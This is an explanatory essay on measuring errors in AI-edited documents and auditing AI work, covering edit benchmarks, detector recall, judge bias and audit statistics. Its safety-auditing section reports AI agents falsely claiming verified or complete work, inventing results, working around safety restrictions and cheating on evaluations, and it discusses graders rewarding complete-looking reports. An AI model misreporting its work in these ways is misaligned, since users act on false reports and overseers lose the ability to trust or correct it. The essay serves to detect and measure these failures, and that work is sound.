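An instruction such as "improve the writing style" has no inverse, because many different originals could produce the same improved text. Summaries and deletions can't be reversed either unless the model keeps a record of what it removed. DELEGATE-52 therefore mostly covers precise edits to structured documents, while much of what people ask of a model is open-ended.

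In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models significantly altered the essays' meaning even when instructed to edit only the grammar. Human revisions of the same essays changed the meaning less and in more varied directions. But the comparison relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and embeddings were among the generic measures that tracked DELEGATE-52's scores poorly. The shift is evidence that the essays changed, but not that any particular fact became wrong.

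Other researchers repeat the same operation many times and compare each version with the first. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. One news sentence was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. With Thai as the intermediate language, the tenth version described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine, and the hundredth described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. Someone who saw only the hundredth version would find it odd but could not recover the original.

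Mohamed and colleagues measured the damage by splitting each new version into small factual claims and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Omitted facts don't lower this score. Llama 3.1 8B lost accuracy roughly 2.5 to 5 times as fast through Thai as through French, depending on the type of text. In a chain with four languages and two models, 5.4% of the claims were still accurate after ten rounds and 4% after 100. The decay slowed here because few accurate claims remained, whereas in DELEGATE-52 it slowed while most of the content was still intact.

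One experiment by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that distortion need not keep growing, although they call it unavoidable. When they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Stricter prompts also helped. They tested models with only seven to nine billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

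A low sampling temperature doesn't prevent every kind of distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that rewriting changes the certainty of statements, and that random word choice does not explain the change. When models rewrote their own output repeatedly, certainty sometimes stabilized and sometimes kept moving in one direction. In a safety plan, "the valve can probably withstand 85 bar" might become "the valve can withstand 85 bar". A parser that extracts only the valve and the number would find no difference.

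A text can stop changing and still contain errors. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier work in which models repeatedly rewrote code, making large changes at first and smaller ones later. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such rewriting as a Markov chain, in which each version depends only on the one before. If a rewrite has changed 80 bar to 85 throughout a plan, the next rewrite starts from 85, and the model may copy that figure into every later version.

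Most studies of repeated distortion also lack a reliable answer key. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that they tend to use translations or social content instead of facts that a program can check. DELEGATE-52 uses parsers, so its evidence is stronger in this respect, but it covers a narrower range of edits.

### Newer models and products with verification

The newest models in the DELEGATE-52 results date from early 2026, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication or scores for later models. Current models may do much better, since GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continued at that pace, models would soon reach the top of the scale.

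*DocOps* (July 2026), a later benchmark of a different kind, has AI agents edit files in their original formats and uses fixed programs to check the results. It doesn't need an inverse for each edit, but it required manual review of the instructions and files. Performance still fell substantially when an agent had to keep track of many steps and preserve the document's structure.

Ordinary use may also differ from the benchmark. In its undated follow-up, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, not a measure of a model's overall capability or of how well users are served. It adds that products can reduce the damage through repeated verification, software that coordinates the steps, and domain-specific tools, and that the simple tools in the experiment do not represent such products. These safeguards could plausibly help, since a program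 that compared the ledger before and after each step could reject an edit that lost an entry. But the follow-up gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much of the loss they prevent.

### A round-trip test for the safety plan

A round-trip test measures how well a model preserves a plan while editing it, so it doesn't detect errors that were already in the plan. If the plan gives the same limit as 80 bar on page 3 and 85 bar on page 41, a perfect model will return both figures and score 100%. The test is useful before a company lets a model reorganize a plan that engineers have already checked.

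Laban told VentureBeat that a team needs three things to build its own version: reversible tasks like those in its real work, a parser and a similarity function. For the chemical store, the tasks could be these:

| Forward edit | Backward edit | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Group the tank descriptions by room and save the original order | Restore the original order | Each tank's pressure limit and leak test |
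| Convert every pressure from bar to psi | Convert back to bar | Each pressure, including the psi values |
| Split the plan into one handbook per team and save the original order | Merge the handbooks | Shift times, promises and rules |

No existing library can parse a safety plan, so a language model would have to extract the facts, as in a contradiction search, and its mistakes would look like editing errors. DELEGATE-52 requires a document to score exactly 1 when compared with itself. An evaluator can adapt this check by extracting the facts from the unedited plan twice. If the two lists differ in six places, six differences after a round trip are no evidence of editing errors. The similarity function should also list the changed facts by severity.

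The same comparison works on real edits that have no inverse. If someone asks a model to make the plan easier to read, the pressure limits, shift times and promised tests should all stay the same. If the company has kept the old version, an evaluator can extract these details from both versions and have an engineer look at every difference.

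## Measuring how much a detector misses

If a detector finds each error in the safety plan with probability 0.55 (its recall), independently of the others, it will miss all three errors 9% of the time (0.45³). If the wrong pressure limit were the only error, the detector would miss it 45% of the time. Now suppose that half of all plans contain one error, the rest contain none, and the detector never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance that a plan contains an error from 50% to 31%, or to 5% if the recall is 0.95. An auditor who doesn't know the recall can't tell which figure applies.

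### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant errors and count how many the detector reports. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), using 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, which were mathematical, numerical, citation-related or in a general category that includes contradictions between the abstract and the body. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. They made one unaltered copy of each paper and three altered ones, with at most four errors per copy so that the altered papers would still resemble real ones.

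Recall varied widely by error type and field. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% of all errors in the astrophysics papers, but 80% of the numerical errors and only 18% of the citation errors. In the machine learning papers, it found 58% of the citation errors. An evaluator therefore has to measure recall separately for each type of error, on documents like those the detector will audit. The test documents should also be of similar length, because Wan and Chen found that judges miss a larger share of contradictions in longer texts. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers of at most 20 pages.

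For the safety plan, an evaluator could plant wrong limits, missing tests and forbidden shifts at distances of 1, 10 and 50 pages, as in the contrastive pairs. Combining the three error types with the three distances gives nine classes. Measuring a recall of about 0.55 to within 10 percentage points takes about 95 errors per class, or 855 in all. At four errors per copy, the evaluator needs 214 copies, preferably made from many different plans.

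A careless edit can let a detector spot an error without comparing pages. If the evaluator deletes tank 7's test but doesn't renumber the sections, the jump from 6.6 to 6.8 reveals the deletion. If a model rewrites the paragraph around a wrong limit, the change in style may draw attention to it, so the same model should also rewrite that paragraph in the control copy, with the correct limit.

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered out easy errors automatically. One model planted errors in image captions, and a second model looked for them without seeing the image. The researchers discarded every error the second model found, told the first model why it had failed, and repeated the process. An evaluator could similarly show a model only the page that contains a planted error, and discard the error if the model finds it.

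People can also judge whether planted errors look natural, but they need real errors for comparison. In *CLFEC*, a 2026 project on correcting Chinese professional writing, two annotators each judged 71.5% of the planted errors natural. They judged 89.5% and 79.5% of the real errors natural.

As with contrastive pairs, the detector should read one copy at a time, with no file names or comments that hint at the answer and no indication of how many errors to expect. A report should count as a success only if it identifies the planted error. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell if chip designs matched their specifications. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

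Someone also has to check that the items labeled as faulty really are. Mahmud found that six designs labeled as faulty worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the faults that the models had seemed to miss. The unaltered copies need checking too, because they may already contain errors. According to *DocPrism* (2025), most recent tests for inconsistencies between code and its documentation assume that the originals are consistent.

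### Whether planted errors are easier to find

Mahmud compared planted and natural errors in the same 42 chip designs. The natural errors were mistakes that language models had made when writing the code. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors and 9 of 504 planted ones. Recall was high for both natural errors (94%) and planted errors (98%), but an evaluator who had tested only planted errors would have expected about a third as many misses on natural errors as there were. Mahmud suggests this is because a planted error changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by plausible code that the model also wrote.

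The gap was much larger for image captions. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 66% of the wrong words in planted errors but 12% of those in errors that Gemini 3 Pro had made when writing the captions. A different mix of errors doesn't explain this, because recall on colours alone was 73% for planted errors and 11% for real ones. The planted errors had passed the filter, which removed errors that sounded implausible but couldn't remove those that were obvious to anyone who looked at the image. A strong model had made the real errors while looking at the image, and other models may misread the same details.

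False citations show a similar pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 detected 85% of those made by altering a real citation but 66% of those generated by a language model. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) suggests why artificial errors made by swapping answers between questions are easier to detect. The swapped answers are off topic, whereas real hallucinations keep the topic and style of a correct answer.

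Planted errors sometimes come close to natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that generated 10,000 artificial errors at each point where a model's step-by-step reasoning had gone wrong, and these included nearly all the mistakes the model had made. A safety plan can go wrong in far more ways, so a similar match is less likely. Until an evaluator has compared planted errors with natural ones, it is safer to treat recall on planted errors as an optimistic estimate of recall on natural ones.

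Errors that models make under deliberately arranged conditions are a middle option, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes them from both natural and artificial errors. An evaluator could have a model edit an engineer-checked plan many times, then use a program to compare its limits, tests and shifts with the original. Any unwanted differences are real model errors, and the evaluator knows where they are. These errors would represent editing mistakes better than mistakes made when writing a plan from scratch.

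### Correcting a reported error rate

An evaluator who knows a detector's precision and recall can estimate the true error rate. Multiplying the number of reports by precision gives the number of real errors among them. Dividing by recall then adds the errors that the detector missed:

true rate ≈ reported rate × precision ÷ recall

The ConStory-Bench checker reported 0.520 errors per 10,000 words in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories. Adjusting for the checker's precision (0.884) and recall (0.550) on planted errors gives an estimated true rate of 0.84 errors per 10,000 words (0.520 × 0.884 ÷ 0.550).

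This estimate assumes that the checker's precision and recall were the same on Claude's stories as on the planted errors. If natural errors are harder to find and recall on them is 0.40, the estimate rises to 1.15. The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Li and colleagues planted equal numbers in five categories, but the checker reported very few narration errors, its weakest category, in Claude's stories. Correcting each category separately and applying the combined adjustment to the total gives about 0.73.

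Precision is even less likely to carry over, because it depends on how common errors are. The test stories had five planted errors each, and the checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. Claude's stories averaged only 0.37 reports each. If false alarms were as frequent in Claude's stories, nearly every report would be false and the true rate would be close to zero. That is unlikely, because the checker made only 0.09 reports per story on GPT-5's stories, which were about as long. Some of the 72 false alarms may also have been real contradictions that nobody planted. The 0.84 figure is a rough estimate, which an evaluator could improve by checking a sample of the reports on Claude's stories by hand.

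A related formula avoids precision by using *specificity*, the share of sound documents that a detector correctly passes. It estimates the share of documents that are faulty:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a company's plans. If it flags 55% of faulty plans (its recall) and passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity), the true share of faulty plans is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 30%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula stays valid when faulty documents become more or less common, provided that recall and specificity don't change.

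A detector's recall and specificity may change when a different model writes the documents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured recall + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. As a judge, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison of the two models, using the same correction for the judge's errors on both made the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. A company that switches to a new writing model should therefore measure its detector's recall again.

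The correction also needs enough hand-labelled examples. In one case Lee and colleagues calculated, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points required about 200 of them, no matter how many unlabelled examples the judge had scored. They recommend labelling about ten sound and ten faulty examples first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

### What finding nothing rules out

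Suppose a detector checks 100 plans and finds none that is faulty. If a share θ of all plans is faulty and the detector catches a faulty plan with probability r, the chance of this result is (1 − rθ)<sup>100</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when rθ is about 3 ÷ 100, so the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty plans is

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (number of plans × recall)

| Recall | Upper limit after 100 plans with no findings | Plans needed for an upper limit of 1% |
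|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3% | 300 |
| 0.55 | 5.5% | 545 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 3,000 |

If the detector rarely detects missing tests, the last row could apply to them. The same 100 clean reports would then be fairly good evidence against wrong pressure limits but almost no evidence against missing tests.

The formula assumes that the 100 plans are a random sample and that their errors are independent. If the plans all came from one template, they would be closer to a single observation. Recall here means the share of faulty plans that the detector catches, which can be higher than its recall on single errors because one plan may have several. It also has to account for mistakes by the people who review the reports, since dismissing a genuine error lowers the recall of the whole process. If recall is uncertain, the evaluator should use the low end of its range.

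The bound describes how often a company's plans are faulty, so it cannot show that the plan for one chemical store is sound. Even with a perfect detector, one clean report gives an upper limit of 95% on that rate.

### Estimating missed errors from two detectors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two detectors' findings to estimate how many errors both missed, so it needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them appear in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), researchers have applied it to software inspection ever since Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

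Suppose one detector finds 20 real errors in a set of plans, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second detector found 10 of the first one's 20 errors, which suggests a recall of one half. If its 15 findings are half of all the errors, there are 30:

total ≈ 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The detectors found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain undetected. Chapman's version of the formula, which suits small numbers, gives (21 × 16 ÷ 11) − 1 = 29.5. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 23 to 36, although the total can't be below the 25 already found.

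The method assumes that the errors one detector finds are no easier for the other to find than the errors it misses. If both detectors tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the plans also omit 10 tests that neither detector can identify as missing. The true total is then 40, but the estimate is still 30. Running one model twice doesn't provide an independent second detector. When Mahmud sampled five answers from each of three models, all five answers from the same model agreed on 93 to 94% of the designs.

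*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that nothing in the estimate reveals the problem. Theodoro used the method to count AI agents' actions from three incomplete records, knowing the true number. When records went missing independently, the 95% intervals contained the true number 95% of the time. The third record could not show certain kinds of action. When the logs lost those actions a fifth more often, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time, though they were barely wider than before.

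In a later test with real losses, Theodoro combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents' work had changed. The intervals were right in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after Theodoro excluded 23 with integrity problems. With the two logs alone, they were right in 10. For the safety plan, an engineer with a list of promises would probably complement a language model better than a second language model would.

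Before comparing the lists, an evaluator has to remove false alarms and match reports of the same error. Two detectors may report the same error differently, with one quoting the 80 bar on page 3 and the other the 85 bar on page 41. If two of the 10 shared errors go unmatched, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. Matching two different errors by mistake lowers the estimate. More detectors would help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors.

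### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered evaluation combines automatic scores for many documents with human scores for a random sample of them. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate the average error in the automatic scores, then adjusts the overall result by that amount.

Suppose a company has 1,000 plans, and engineers check 100 of them, chosen at random. They find an average of 3.1 errors per plan, while the detector reports 2.1 for the same plans. In the other 900 plans, the detector reports an average of 2.0. The corrected estimate is 2.0 + (3.1 − 2.1) = 3.0 errors per plan. The full formula includes a weight λ, which controls how much the detector counts:

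estimate = λ × (detector's average on unchecked plans) + average of (human score − λ × detector's score) on checked plans

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 gives the engineers' average without using the detector. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of scores vary together, and the evaluator can estimate it from the checked plans.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six WMT datasets by estimating the difference in quality between pairs of translation systems. They used human scores for 20 to 200 passages and automatic scores for another 800. When they relied only on GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding the human scores brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with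 human scores alone.

When there are many unchecked documents, using automatic scores reduces the human annotation needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores, so a correlation of 0.6 would reduce it by about 36%. Gao and colleagues also warn that their standard significance test can give too many false positives when the human-scored sample is small.

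The method treats the human scores as correct, so if the engineers overlook half the missing tests, the corrected estimate will leave them out too. The usual version also requires the evaluator to choose the sample without looking at earlier results, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions that relax this requirement. The result is an average, so it doesn't show which of the 900 unchecked plans contain the errors.

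### Choosing what to check

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate but can easily miss rare, serious errors. Suppose a company's plans have 10,000 sections, of which 20 contain a critical error. An engineer who reads 300 sections at random has a 54% chance of reading none of those 20.

Suppose instead that the engineer knows which 1,000 sections deal with pressure, gas or valves, and 15 of the 20 errors are in those. Reading 200 of these sections and 100 of the others lowers the chance of finding no errors to about 3%. To estimate the total, the engineer counts each error from the first group five times and each error from the second group 90 times, because one in five sections was checked in the first group and one in 90 in the second. Three errors in the first group and none in the second would give an estimate of 15.

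The engineer still needs to sample the second group. Finding no errors in 100 of its 9,000 sections shows only that at most about 3% of them, or 270 sections, are faulty, and that assumes the engineer missed nothing. Without the sample, the engineer would have no upper limit on how many of its sections are faulty. Dangerous errors can also occur in sections that look harmless, such as a shift table that leaves nobody on duty during a delivery.

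Reading the sections that a detector scores as most suspicious is a good way to find errors but a poor way to measure recall, because the errors it misses are mostly in sections with low scores. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a set of checks that caught 81% of the errors planted in a simulated scientific database, but only 57% of corrupted digits, which often leave a plausible value. To measure what such checks miss, someone has to read a random sample of the entries that passed.

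A random sample of pages, like a random sample of clauses, rarely includes both halves of a contradiction. It is better to choose tanks or promises and read everything the plan says about each. The engineer could check every tank with dangerous contents and a random few of the others. With only 12 tanks, checking all of them may take less time than designing the sample.

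## What safety auditing requires of a detector

A detector that is good enough to compare translation systems may be unfit for safety auditing, where people act on a single document. An engineer may release a software change because an AI agent reported testing it. A regulator may rely on the figures in a developer's evaluation report. A company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may depend on promises made in earlier documents. Plant operators and nurses follow written procedures, often without time to compare one page with another.

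### Documented cases

Some of the best evidence comes from system cards, which are AI developers' published reports on their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes problems in a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 uses, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented details. Anthropic used Claude to find these problems, so the counts depend on how well a model checks work from its own family.

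In one case, Claude changed a revenue reporting workflow and described the result as "verified end-to-end". It had checked the workflow's structure but never run it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. In another case, Claude reported a security flaw based on a test session that turned out to contain "zero events".

Users elsewhere describe similar problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agent failures, attributes 10.3% of the accounts to agents misreporting what they had done. This is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents misreport across all tasks.

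*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overclaim when reviewing files. The researchers asked twelve models to review collections of files, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

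System cards also contain silent inconsistencies. For one test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first listed "a 1M token limit", which Anthropic corrected to "an unlimited token budget". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview misattributed one quotation, which came from a different model. The Claude Opus 4.6 card described a safety commitment as covering "all future models" above a certain capability level, which Anthropic corrected because the original commitment covered only "all future frontier models". Anthropic didn't say in the corrections whether a person or a model made the mistakes. But each wrong sentence was plausible in context, and a reader could find the error only by checking another document or the test settings.

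### Serious errors and missing reference texts

The 16 false reports of finished work make up less than 2% of Anthropic's sample, so they would hardly affect an average quality score. Even rarer behaviour can be more serious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found the model had worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An audit therefore needs findings listed by severity and a separate recall figure for the most dangerous types of error.

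A false claim of completeness can also hide other errors, because someone who trusts it has no reason to look again. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

Such a report usually has no reference text, because nobody writes a second, correct account of the same work. Smyth and colleagues instead checked the agent's claims against the log and the list of files it was supposed to review, both of which they already had.

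A detector also has to distinguish important omissions from ordinary brevity. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The share was about the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work. A detector that flagged every unmentioned action would give the auditor too many false alarms. It should flag a file the agent did not read if the user asked for a review of every file.

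### Findings that a person can check

A detector should quote both conflicting passages for every problem it reports, because its verdict may be wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the session log supported claims in the agents' reports, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they judged unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. They could discover these errors only because they had each claim and its log side by side.

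For an agent's report, one quotation comes from the report and the other from the log. If the agent never ran a test, the log has no line to quote. The detector should then show what it searched, such as the complete list of commands in the session, so that an auditor can confirm that the test isn't there.

Auditors can still judge wrongly when they have quotations. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. Evaluators should therefore test whether auditors reach the right decision with the quotations, not just whether auditors find the quotations helpful.

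### Judges that share the writer's errors

An LLM judge may overlook errors in text by its own model or a related one. This can happen because the judge favours such text (self-preference) or because it makes the same mistakes.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference on tasks where a program could determine whether an output met each criterion. They counted how often a judge passed an output that had actually failed:

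self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the program may misunderstand it again when it judges the result, so a high ratio need not indicate favouritism.

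Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations, where self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about emergency referrals and criteria describing something an answer should not do were particularly susceptible to it. A judge's self-preference may therefore be greatest on the rules that matter most in a clinical procedure.

Hiding the writer's identity doesn't solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even without knowing who had written it. Revealing the identities slightly reduced the effect. Anthropic tested the effect of the name alone by giving Claude Mythos 5.1 the same transcripts of bad behaviour with different authors named. The model scored them only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was the author. This suggests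 little favouritism towards a name, but the test doesn't measure errors that the writer and the judge share.

Using a judge from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges scored 39 models and gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable, though the models tested are now old.

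A panel of judges is less independent than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, then

effective number of independent judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far less often than nine independent judges would have been. About half of the mistakes that all nine shared were false reports of a contradiction. An auditor could dismiss these after reading both passages, but contradictions that all nine missed would stay hidden. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the panel would probably do better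 on a clear conflict such as 80 and 85 bar. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for choices between two answers, where ten judges were worth about 3.5. Changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. This raises a further concern about agents' reports.

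None of these studies tested contradictions across a long document, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor recall on caption errors by Gemini 3 Pro suggests that the problem extends beyond short answers. An auditor should choose a judge from a different family than the writer and read every problem any judge reports, since a majority vote would discard an error that only one judge found. The remaining effort is better spent on a check that fails in different ways from the judges, such as a program that compares numbers or a review by an engineer who knows the tanks.

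### Scores that developers optimise

A score becomes less informative once developers use it to choose the text it measures or to train the model that writes that text. Some translation systems, for example, generate several translations and submit the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour such systems.

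Kocmi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by combining several metrics with two LLM judges, but some developers had trained their systems on scores from the same judging method. Scores on the combined metrics also tend to be correlated, so a system optimised for one may gain on the others too. In English–Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score from one of the judges, GPT-4.1, but came eighth overall. It isn't clear from the preliminary ranking whether optimisation caused the difference. Kocmi and colleagues considered human evaluation more reliable and replaced the automatic ranking with it wherever it was available.

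The same thing can happen to a safety plan even if no one intends to mislead. Suppose a company generates 20 drafts, each with three errors, and keeps one in which its detector finds nothing. At a recall of 0.55, the detector will miss all three errors in a draft 9% of the time. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 drafts is 1 − 0.91<sup>20</sup>, or about 85%, so the company would probably end up with a clean report on a plan that still has three errors.

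Training can have a similar effect. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders prefer reports that look complete, a model may learn to write such reports without doing all the work. They did not test this explanation, though they note that OpenAI blamed a similar cause for false claims by its o3 model.

A company can use a detector to improve its drafts, but the final audit should use a different one that nobody has used for training or selection. People should also check random samples of the documents that pass. If the audit detector's results keep improving but people find as many errors in these samples as before, the results no longer track the errors the company cares about.

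### Error or misreporting

An agent's report rarely shows how an inconsistency arose. An agent that describes its work as "verified end-to-end" may mean only that it checked the structure from start to finish, or it may have confused what it planned with what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan.

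Evaluators often describe the behaviour without assigning a motive. Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false if the log contradicts it, whatever the reason. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the label "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Anthropic writes that there is "no bright line" between a model ignoring mistakes and missing them.

A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that its output does not. In a chat with no means of running code, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game and added, "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had run neither. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the translation at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". This suggests that the model internally represented the claim as false, which the reply alone could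 not have shown. But Anthropic chose the example from conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, and the translation may be inaccurate. Auditors outside the company rarely have access to such evidence.

Asking the agent for an explanation doesn't establish the cause either. After a user questioned the supposed security flaw, Claude described its own wording as dishonest, but that explanation was also generated text. An audit should record what conflicts with what, and leave the cause open unless separate evidence supports one. The document needs the same correction whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when a company decides whether to trust the agent with the next task.

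### Consistent but false

A contradiction search cannot detect a false statement that the rest of the document supports. In another case from Anthropic's sample, Claude, monitoring a software release, reported that it looked healthy. An hour later, it reported that it still saw no reason to reverse the release. The two messages agreed, but Claude had searched for only one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. Only the system's error records could show that both were wrong.

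An audit therefore needs records that the document's writer did not produce. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), independent logs exposed false statements in some agents' final reports. The right record depends on the document, and each leaves something open:

| Document | Outside record | What the record doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report of its work | Log of commands and opened files | Whether the agent drew the right conclusions |
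| Evaluation report | Test settings, transcripts and raw results | Whether the test measures the real risk |
| Safety case | Original commitments and test results | Whether the argument covers every hazard |
| Operating procedure | Manufacturer's data sheet and gauge readings | Whether the crew follows the procedure |
| Clinical procedure | Treatment guidelines and patient records | Whether an individual patient needs an exception |

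In Smyth and colleagues' test, agents reported a planted defect only 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines appeared in the log. An auditor can therefore use a log to prove that a review was incomplete, but not that a complete review was good.

### Whether better models make audits unnecessary

Better models may reduce the need for separate audits. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's earlier model, Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Agents can also check their own work before reporting it. Running the revenue workflow once would have exposed the error that Claude's structural checks missed.

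That kind of verification works because the result comes from outside the model. A model that only rereads its own text may repeat its mistakes. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help either. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the agents more often opened every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap 83 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete.

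The developers still use separate checks. OpenAI regards better alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour, but it also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its published estimates of models' capabilities.

The case for auditing everything weakens as errors become rarer. Suppose auditing a plan takes four hours and finds every serious error. If one plan in five has such an error, finding one takes an average of 20 hours. If one in 500 does, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of an engineer's time. That much work may be justified to prevent an explosion at a chemical store, but for routine documents a company would do better to check a random sample and audit the rest only if the sample contains serious errors.
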